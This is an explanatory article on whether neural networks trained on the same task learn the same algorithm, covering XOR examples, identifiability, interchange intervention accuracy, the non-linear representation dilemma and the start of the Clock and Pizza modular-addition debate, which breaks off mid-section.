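# Do neural networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm, and can behaviour or activations tell us which one?

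## Functions, algorithms and training runs: what can be the same and what can differ

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training program starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on many examples, and changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. A *run* is one training of one network. The *seed* is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A different seed leads to different weights, usually with about the same performance. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of identical design from different random starting points, and each classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly.

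Even when scores are that close, the networks may arrive at their answers differently. This possibility matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most studies in the field examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. We therefore typically don't know whether the same mechanism would appear under another seed.

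### One truth table, two algorithms

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There is more than one way to work it out. Writing ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", two of them are:

- *a* or *b*, but not both *a* and *b*: (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b)
- *a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*: (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (b ∧ ¬a)

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a without b | b without a | XOR |
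|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input columns and the last column together give the *function*, meaning which output goes with which input. Both formulas compute the same function. An *algorithm* is the sequence of intermediate quantities and steps that leads from input to output, and the two formulas use different algorithms. On the input (1, 1), both intermediate values are 1 in the "or, but not both" formula and 0 in the "one without the other" formula.

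The level below the algorithm is the *implementation*, the particular weights and neurons that carry it out in one network. Suppose each neuron fires (outputs 1) when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and outputs 0 otherwise. A network can implement "or, but not both" with one neuron that fires when *a* + *b* exceeds 0.5 (an "or"), a second that fires when *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5 (an "and"), and an output that subtracts the second from the first. It can implement "one without the other" with one neuron that fires when *a* − *b* exceeds 0.5, another that fires when *b* − *a* exceeds 0.5, and an output that adds them. Moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, or spreading the "or" over four neurons, changes the implementation but not the algorithm.

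### Differences that do not count

Some differences between two networks are only differences in how their neurons are ordered. Shuffling the neurons within one layer of a trained network, and their outgoing weights to match, rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes. Li and colleagues start their comparison from this fact. The first layer of their classifier had 96 channels (the image-network counterpart of neurons), which allows 96! orderings, roughly 10¹⁵⁰, all with identical outputs.

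Rotation is a second case. The *activations* of a layer are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and a list of them, h, is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If W stands for the weights that read this list, then for any rotation R,

W h = (W R⁻¹)(R h).

Rotating a network's whole activation space leaves its output unchanged if the next step reverses the rotation. This requires a place where the network only adds and multiplies, whereas reordering neurons works anywhere because each neuron applies its threshold separately. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make the same point about changes of coordinates in general: if the step that computes a quantity changes with it, the new description still reproduces the network's output.

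Neither operation alters the steps. Each intermediate quantity still depends on the input in the same way and feeds the same later computation, and only its location in the network changes. For the same reason, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did not count two explanations of an XOR network as different if they differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

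These symmetries make it pointless to compare neuron 17 in one run with neuron 17 in another. Li and colleagues instead paired each unit with the unit in the other network that correlated with it best. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. They also found groups of units that spanned the same small subspace in several networks although the individual units differed, so part of the mismatch between neurons came from the networks using different coordinates for the same subspace. Coordinates didn't explain all of the mismatch, because some features in one network had no counterpart in another.

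### The same algorithm at what level of detail?

Whether two networks count as running the same algorithm also depends on how detailed a description we choose. Describing XOR in one step, as "return 1 if the inputs differ", doesn't distinguish the two formulas. If the description includes every threshold, changing one from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a different algorithm. Sun and Toneva consider both extremes. If the description is a single box from input to output, and nothing restricts how the network's internals map onto it, every network with the right outputs implements it. If the description is the network itself, and only one mapping is allowed, only that network implements it. They argue that defining an algorithm without any level of abstraction gives pathological verdicts about sameness, and they reserve the word "interpretation" for an algorithm at a stated level.

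One of their experiments shows how much the level can matter. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two rely on counting. They built each procedure into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and generated 100 variants of each transformer. They then measured how hard it was to tell two procedures apart from their activations alone, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. The average was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. The experiment therefore contains two algorithms or six, depending on how finely we divide them, and the activations reflect both groupings. The same choice of level underlies much of the argument over whether two methods of modular addition, nicknamed the Clock and the Pizza,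 are really different.

An explanation can also hold at one level and fail at another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed.

### Tools for looking inside

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there but not that the network uses it, a distinction Hu and colleagues trace through both neuroscience and machine learning. For example, if we add a spare neuron that computes "*a* without *b*" to the XOR ("or, but not both") network and set its outgoing weight to zero, a probe will read "*a* without *b*" perfectly, even though the output never depends on that neuron.

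*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses particular activations. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some activations with those recorded on a different input, and checks whether the output changes. *Ablation*, a cruder method, replaces activations with zeros or an average. The choice between them can reverse a conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines twelve neurons that seemed to matter when Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular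 country. Hu and colleagues note that even a clear patching effect doesn't establish what a component does. Other components can also partly compensate for a disabled one.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think performs a task. This use of the term comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which traced, among other things, how an image network builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. A circuit is *faithful* to the extent that it reproduces the full network's behaviour. One common measure is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network.

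*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, tests a complete proposed algorithm. It needs an *alignment map*, a function that translates activations into the variables of the algorithm ("this neuron holds *a and b*"). The test then runs as follows:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source.
3. Do the same in the network, with the activations that the map assigns to that variable.
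4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

IIA is the fraction of base–source pairs on which they do. XOR has four inputs and therefore sixteen pairs; for larger tasks researchers sample.

If the base input is (1, 1) and the source input is (0, 0), XOR is 0 on both, so the outputs don't show which algorithm is being used. Under "or, but not both", replacing the base's value of "*a* and *b*" with the source's changes it from 1 to 0 while "*a* or *b*" stays at 1, so the output becomes 1. Under "one without the other", both variables are 0 on both inputs, so no swap can change the output. The two algorithms therefore differ in how they respond to swaps, although they agree on every ordinary input.

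A common test case for language models is *indirect-object identification*, which Wang and colleagues studied in 2022. The model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The task is useful for studying circuits because it is easy to vary and a short procedure solves it (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other). A model that always output the second name would also get this sentence right, but it would fail if the sentence began "When Mary and John". Sun and Toneva report that earlier studies found one circuit for the task in two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and a different one, consistent across sizes, in Pythia, a family of openly released research models.

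### Identifiability

The terms for asking whether evidence singles out one explanation come from statistics and econometrics. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) surveys more than two dozen variants of the term "identification" and reduces them to one idea: a quantity is *identifiable* if the observable data, together with the model's assumptions, determine it uniquely. If two values of the quantity would produce the same observations even with unlimited data, it is not identifiable.

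Consider a neural network with two weights in a row, u and v, that computes y = u·v·x. Measuring x and y determines the product u·v, but no number of measurements can distinguish u = 2, v = 3 from u = 1, v = 6. It would help to add an assumption, such as u = 1, or a new kind of observation, such as the value of the network's one internal activation, u·x.

*A general theory of identification* (2020) defines the identification region as the set of values compatible with the data and the assumptions. If we see only the truth table of XOR, both formulas lie in that region, and testing more inputs will not rule out either. Access to activations and interventions may shrink the region, but how much depends on which alignment maps we accept.

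Méloux and colleagues applied the idea to interpretability. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of validity standards. Two explanations conflict if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Disagreement about location matters much less than disagreement about the algorithm's steps when asking whether networks learn the same algorithm.

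### Three questions that are easy to confuse

*Do different runs learn different algorithms?* Answering this takes several trained networks and a way to compare them at a stated level of detail.

*Do the activations of one run fix a single explanation?* To test this, researchers keep the network the same and look for a second explanation that passes the same tests. Méloux and colleagues did this in networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations, and found that two different algorithms for XOR both passed in one network. Yavuz looked for something similar in pretrained language models. One model answers "Scar" to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*, but copying in the activations of twelve neurons from a simpler question about the main character changes its answer to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve, for this riddle and others like it. In 17 of the 28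 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This is good evidence that no single set of neurons is responsible, but weaker evidence of different algorithms, since the two subsets may well be doing the same job.

An interpretation method can give different answers to the same question about the same network when only the method's own settings change. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them on the same activations from Meta's Llama 3 8B with different seeds, and in one case only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as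 Statistical Estimation*, found a similar problem in searches for circuits, where small changes to the input data or to the method's settings produced very different circuits.

Confusing these questions leads to bad inferences. Suppose an analysis of run A yields "or, but not both" and an analysis of run B yields "one without the other". The runs may have learned different algorithms, or each network may admit both explanations and the search stopped at a different one each time, or the method may be so unstable that repeating it on run A would have given the other answer. Repeating the analysis on run A takes little work and should come first, because the variation between repeats on one run is the baseline for judging any difference between runs. Agreement between runs can also mislead, because a method that only tests for one formula may report that formula for every run.

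Statisticians make a similar distinction between identification and estimation. Lewbel puts identification first, because no estimator can converge on a quantity that the data do not determine. More data or averaging can improve a noisy method, but neither will break a tie between two valid explanations. The two problems overlap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that many features that vary between sparse autoencoders belong to small subspaces that are reproducible. In a synthetic model where they knew the true features, the autoencoders could recover the subspace, but nothing determined the individual features within it. At least part of the method's apparent unreliability therefore came from trying to recover features that were not identifiable.

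### The universality hypothesis

In 2015, Li and colleagues used the name convergent learning for the idea that separate training runs arrive at similar internals. They found that networks shared a core of features, but that some also learned rarer features that others did not. Olah and colleagues returned to the idea in 2020 under the name *universality*, as the third of three deliberately speculative claims. They proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, having seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four families of image networks. They described this evidence as anecdotal and warned that correlated neurons need not be the same feature, since a fur detector and a dog detector will often fire together. They wrote that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if universality held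 in its strongest sense, but would have to study a handful of important models one at a time if it were mostly false.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under *strong universality*, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under *weak universality*, the models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. They concluded that all the networks used one family of algorithms, but that the random seed influenced which members of the family each network learned. They took this as strong support for weak universality and as evidence against strong universality.

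Whether a set of runs learned one algorithm or several depends on the level of description. If ten networks learn different algorithms from the same family, a researcher who describes only the family will count one algorithm, while a researcher who distinguishes its members will count several. Biderman and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats seed-specific details as noise. That is reasonable for a theory of what training produces, but an explanation of one particular model has to include those details because they are part of how it works.

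## What proofs say about recovering an algorithm from behaviour or from activations

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what people store when they form a mental image. Allan Paivio, Stephen Kosslyn and others thought it was something like a picture, while Zenon Pylyshyn and others thought it was a set of abstract propositions about the scene. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavioural experiments could not settle the question. An experiment can only test a representation together with the processes that operate on it, so two theories with different representations can predict the same behaviour if their processes also differ in a way that compensates.

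Anderson's proof treats the mind as three functions. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal state, T transforms that state, and D turns the result into a response, so the response to S is D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival theory with a different kind of internal state, and let f be a function that translates each state of the first theory into a state of the rival without merging any two. We can build the rival's processes from the original ones:

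E′ = f ∘ E,  T′ = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹,  D′ = D ∘ f⁻¹,

where ∘ means "apply the function on the right first". Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so D′(T′(E′(S))) = D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus.

Anderson works through a task in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty cells, turns it in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional theory, the mind holds a list of line segments with their lengths and angles, and changes the number for the letter's orientation in small steps. Both theories need one step per small turn, so both predict longer reaction times for letters further from upright. Anderson thought a rival theory could mimic reaction times in general, because it passes through one state for each state of the original. If the translation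 makes the rival's steps slower, its defender can suppose that the underlying machinery is faster, and too little was known about the brain to rule that out.

### What timing and errors can add

This proof covers less than it seems to, because the two theories go through the same steps. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also match one to one and occur in the same order. Anderson's T and T′ are strongly equivalent by construction, since f matches their states. Anderson shares the feeling that the distinction between two such models is almost meaningless. In the terms used here, T and T′ are one algorithm in two sets of coordinates, like a network before and after a rotation that its next layer undoes.

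Anderson's construction doesn't apply to the two XOR formulas, because no one-to-one f can translate between their intermediate values. In "or, but not both", the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same pair of intermediate values, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce different pairs. In "one without the other", (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same pair, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce different pairs. Measuring something other than the output might therefore distinguish the two formulas.

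Reaction time can sometimes distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds, then two seconds later showed them a single digit and asked whether it had been on the list. Reaction time rose with the length of the list, so people were not checking the whole list at once. It did not depend on the digit's position, which suggests that they searched to the end even after finding a match. A search that stopped at the match would have given the same answers, but its timing would have depended on the digit's position.

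Buller argues, however, that such evidence can favour one algorithm over another only if each kind of computational state corresponds to a kind of brain state. Otherwise nothing connects the number of steps with the time taken. Buller also takes Sternberg's result as a warning against choosing the simplest or most efficient algorithm when several fit the data equally well, because the brain apparently doesn't always use it. Anderson had found that parsimony favoured a single propositional code, whereas efficiency favoured separate codes for pictures, words and propositions.

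Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, disputed Anderson's assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Such differences could show up in errors. If memory is limited, a system that stores a coarse grid will blur fine detail, while one that stores a shortened list of line segments will lose whole strokes.

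Timing reveals little about the algorithm in most neural networks, since a single pass runs through the same number of layers whatever the input. Errors can still show that two networks differ, because networks that make different mistakes compute different functions and so must differ at some level of detail. But networks that make the same mistakes may still compute their answers by different steps.

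### When outputs fix the weights

For some neural networks, behaviour reveals almost everything. Take a network with one hidden layer of h neurons that computes

u(x) = s + a₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₕ tanh(wₕ·x + bₕ).

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, wᵢ and bᵢ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron i, and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the network's function, and neither does reversing the signs of wᵢ, bᵢ and aᵢ together, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that these are the only ways to change the weights of a minimal network without changing its function.

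A network is minimal if no smaller one computes the same function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) lists the ways in which a network can fail this condition:

- a neuron has zero outgoing weight, and so contributes nothing;
- a neuron has zero incoming weight, and so contributes only a constant;
- two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones, and can be merged.

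*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) gives an elementary proof of the uniqueness result. If two minimal networks compute the same function, their difference is zero for every input. Combining the terms for neurons whose incoming weights and biases match, up to sign, turns this difference into a weighted sum of distinct tanh curves plus a constant. Such curves cannot cancel each other everywhere, so every coefficient must be zero. Every neuron in each network therefore has a partner in the other with the same weights and bias, up to sign. The two networks can differ only in the order and signs of their neurons, which do not affect the algorithm.

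Fefferman and Markel extended the result to any number of layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. For almost every choice of weights, knowing a network's output for every input is enough to determine its architecture, weights and thresholds.

If two runs of this kind computed exactly the same function, they would therefore have to use the same algorithm. This is consistent with the XOR example, because the two XOR networks agree only on the four inputs in the truth table. For *a* = *b* = 0.6, the "or, but not both" network returns 1, because the sum of 1.2 passes the "or" threshold of 0.5 but not the "and" threshold of 1.5. The "one without the other" network returns 0, because the difference is zero. Someone who could test every real-valued input could therefore tell the two apart. The theorems don't cover these networks, which use thresholds instead of tanh, but the same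 reasoning applies.

Nobody can do this with a large network. A test set is finite, and a language model accepts only sequences of words or word fragments, with no inputs in between. Two runs also never agree exactly, even on the inputs people test. Large networks often have spare capacity, and neurons that almost duplicate each other or contribute almost nothing can change considerably with little effect on the output. The conditions in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* rule out exact coincidences between weights but allow near-coincidences.

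Modern networks also have symmetries that tanh networks lack. Many use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. If you double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same.

Even where the theorems apply, recovering every weight from a network's outputs would not explain its algorithm. Interpretability researchers start with all the weights and still have to work out what algorithm they implement.

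### Similar outputs, dissimilar representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) studied linear networks with two layers of weights, y = W₂W₁x, which are simple enough to solve exactly. It found that two such networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, or different functions with similar representations.

Both possibilities follow from the equation. The second layer can undo any invertible matrix G, not just a rotation, if GW₁ replaces W₁ and W₂G⁻¹ replaces W₂. A rotation preserves the distances between the activations for different inputs, but G may also stretch some directions and shrink others, so inputs with similar activations in one network can have very different ones in the other. Conversely, two networks may have the same W₁, and therefore the same hidden activations, but produce different outputs because W₂ differs.

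Braun and colleagues found that networks robust to random noise in their weights have much less freedom, because they must use representations specific to the task. The two-weight network y = u·v·x illustrates why. If small independent errors of variance σ² affect both weights, the variance of the output error is approximately σ²(u² + v²)x². When u·v = 6, u² + v² is 37 for the weights 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and at its minimum of 12 when both weights equal √6. Robustness therefore favours the balanced solution. If something in training rewards robustness, separate runs may end up more alike than their outputs alone would require. The exact results hold for linear networks, and Braun and colleagues used simulations for nonlinear ones.

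It also matters whether two models' outputs are exactly equal or only nearly equal. Many models, including language models, score each possible answer y by a product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the model's final representation of the input x and g(y) is a learned list of numbers for the answer. They then convert the scores into probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If two models give exactly the same probabilities, these products must be equal for every answer. If the answers' lists are also varied enough, one model's representation is a fixed linear transformation of the other's.

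*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have nearly equal output distributions but dissimilar representations. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions p and p′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p′) under p. The proof uses pairs of models with a scale factor. As the factor grows, both models put almost all their probability on the same answer and the divergence shrinks towards zero, but their representations remain dissimilar.

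For example, suppose two models choose between two answers, and one gives the right answer a probability of 99.99% while the other gives it 99.9999%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is only about 0.0004, but the log-ratios of the two answers' probabilities, which the representations have to produce, are 9.2 and 13.8. The paper also defines a stricter distance, based on log-probabilities, under which close models do have similar representations. But ordinary training minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so two runs can both come close to the best possible loss without having similar representations.

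### Interchange intervention accuracy, formally

Anderson made one exception to his conclusion, for "decisive physiological data", which he thought no one was likely to obtain. With a neural network we can record every activation and change any of them, and IIA relies on this access.

Let h(x) be the activations of one layer on input x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that the network's answer is F(h(x)). The alignment map is here an invertible function φ that rewrites the activations as a new list of the same length. The researcher assigns a block of the new list to a variable v of the algorithm. For a base input b and a source input s, let z(b, s) be the list that has the block for v from φ(h(s)) and everything else from φ(h(b)). Let A(b; v ← v(s)) be the algorithm's output on b when v has the value it takes on s. Over N pairs of inputs,

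IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ F(φ⁻¹(z(b, s))) = A(b; v ← v(s)) ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. The definition extends to several variables, each with its own block. Giving each variable its own block matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network a variable sits.

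Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, construct a small network in which φ can leave the activations unchanged. The network receives four bits and decides whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), that is, whether both pairs match or neither does. Two neurons in its first hidden layer compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero. Their outputs are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they encode the variable "the first pair matches".

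Usually nobody knows φ in advance. A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust φ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's, then measures IIA on other pairs. Because the search optimises the same agreement that IIA measures, the score depends on how flexible φ is allowed to be.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on φ the test excludes nothing. For any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions, some alignment map gives perfect agreement on all swaps. The conditions are:

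1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The algorithm must also solve the task, so "any algorithm" means any procedure with the right outputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third condition can fail because some language models can never rank certain words first, but such failures seem rare in practice.

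The proof builds φ one layer at a time. In a layer that has to hold a single variable v, no two inputs share the same activations, so the activations identify the input. Only countably many activation vectors occur, and a single real-valued coordinate can take a different value for each, so we can choose φ so that each new coordinate identifies the input by itself. The coordinate for v then determines the value of v, whatever variable v is.

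A swap puts the source's serial number in the coordinate for v and leaves the base's serial number in the others. This mixture never occurs when the network runs normally, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ turns it into. The mixture determines both inputs, and so the output that the algorithm gives after the swap. By the third condition, there are activations from which the rest of the network produces that output. There are uncountably many, so we can send the mixture to activations we haven't used yet. Once we have done this for every mixture, the network and the algorithm give the same output after every swap, and φ is still invertible because we never used the same activations twice.

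The network contributes only distinct activations for distinct inputs and, for each output, some activations that produce it. The algorithm itself runs inside φ, which works out the correct answer to each swap and looks up activations that will produce that answer.

The XOR networks show why the second condition matters. In the "one without the other" network, both hidden neurons are 0 on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no map, however flexible, can recover "*a* and *b*" from them, and the theorem doesn't apply. But if the thresholds were smooth curves and the weights were slightly uneven, as they would be after training, a neuron might have the value 0.001 on one of these inputs and 0.002 on the other. This difference has no noticeable effect on the output, but an arbitrary map can use it to separate the two inputs and assign them the values of any variable.

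Philosophers of mind had already met this difficulty. According to early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states preserves the transitions between them. Geiger and colleagues recall that a series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy, and they ask which mappings should be allowed.

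### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists but doesn't guarantee that a search will find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility on two tasks. The simplest map left the activations unchanged, the next was linear (in practice a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and the most flexible were invertible neural networks of varying size.

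The hierarchical equality task asks whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), as in the four-bit example, but each xᵢ is a list of four real numbers. Sutter and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to solve the task with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, both for an algorithm that first computes both equalities and for one that computes only the left-hand equality. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to the maximum in every layer. A researcher who used linear maps would conclude that the equalities were easy to find early in the network and hard to find later, but the results with nonlinear maps don't support that conclusion.

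They also tried the search on untrained networks with random weights. The most flexible map reached an IIA of more than 80% on the algorithm with both equalities, which is not perfect but is well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two outputs. A third algorithm, which copies x₁ and then computes the answer in one step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, even in the trained network. Further tests suggested that the information about x₁ was present but the map was too small to use it. In principle, then, some map fits any algorithm, but a search does not always find it.

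The results were starker for indirect-object identification in Pythia language models. Nonlinear maps aligned the proposed algorithm with models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. If A comes third, as in "John and Mary … John gave the drink to", the answer is B, and otherwise it is A. IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every training stage tested, including the start.

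An untrained model has not learned the algorithm, so the agreement must come from the map. A further experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this, since IIA was low when they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. The maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so they had not simply memorised individual inputs, but what they had learned was tied to those names. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about implementation are best explored alongside generalisation and prediction.

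### Restricting the map to linear functions

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. The proof then fails, because a linear map cannot send each mixture of activations to a separately chosen point. The restriction also makes the scores more informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear IIA followed the model's accuracy during training and came close to 100% only when training was complete. Sun and Toneva also use linear maps to define a network's representation.

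The restriction is based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks store each concept along a direction, or in a flat subspace, of their activation space. In the classic example, the difference between the activations for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes such patterns as common but seldom perfect. In one of its experiments, a measure of parallelism between the differences rose and fell during training, then levelled off well below its maximum.

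Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found nonlinear encodings, including work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Some of the best-known cases are weaker evidence against linear maps than they appear. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. But a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can assign the whole plane to the variable "day". In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model realised nonlinearly.

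If the hypothesis fails for some variable, a linear search will miss it. The third layer of the equality network is an example. The equalities may still be there in a nonlinear form that the network uses, or the flexible map may have recomputed them from whatever information remained, and we cannot tell which from IIA. We also cannot test the hypothesis by comparing IIA scores unless we already have a view on which maps are legitimate. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the hypothesis is supported when linear IIA follows the model's accuracy, but say they cannot justify this formally. They also found that linear IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may solve part of the task itself.

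Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful classifier may learn to compute a quantity that isn't already in the activations. They proposed controls for memorisation and ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on one standard. Using a simple map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found competing algorithms in tiny networks without using flexible maps.

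*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) raised a more direct objection by showing that linear maps can also produce agreement with an algorithm the network does not use. Its thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly matches verbs to subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". It then adds one neuron that holds −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. Like the spare neuron in the XOR network, this neuron has no effect on the output.

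An alignment map could treat the diagonal between the gender neuron and the model's number direction as a single variable. If the value along the number direction is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural, "the man" has the coordinates (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" has (+1, −0.5). Swapping the diagonal component of "the woman" into "the man" adds 1 to both coordinates, which gives (0, +0.5), and the model continues with "are". The map has used the gender direction, which separates the inputs, to push the activations along the unrelated number direction, which controls the output. This makes the subject's gender appear to control the number of the verb.

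Real models have no such added neuron, but they have many directions that separate inputs and many that steer outputs. Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. They used distributed alignment search with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. This failure is narrower than the one in the 2025 theorem, because it needs two suitable directions to exist already and does not make every algorithm fit. It is also difficult to decide whether a particular feature is parasitic, because the definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the network's normal operation. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that defining independence inside a deep network is far from trivial.

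## Modular addition: the Clock and Pizza algorithms and the dispute over whether they differ

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at some number p, as hours do on a clock face, where 10 plus 3 is 1. Much of the work on it uses p = 59, so 54 + 44 gives 39 instead of 98. There are then only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, and a small network can learn to answer all of them correctly. Two such networks give the same answer to every input, so they can differ only in how they reach it and how strongly they favour it.

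In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer that had learned modular addition. (Grokking is when a network suddenly succeeds on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples.) The network placed the numbers on circles and added their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this method the Clock and reported that a closely related network used a different one, which they called the Pizza. Their result became a well-known counterexample to the universality hypothesis, but in 2025 another group argued that the two kinds of network use the same method.

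### The Clock: adding angles by multiplying

A network first turns each number into an *embedding*, a list of values that it learns during training. In the Clock, two coordinates of the embedding place the number *a* on a circle:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the *frequency*. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle. With k = 17, consecutive numbers are 17 places apart, and neighbours differ by 7, because 7 × 17 = 119 is one more than 2 × 59.

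The network then adds the two angles, using the identities

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,
sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

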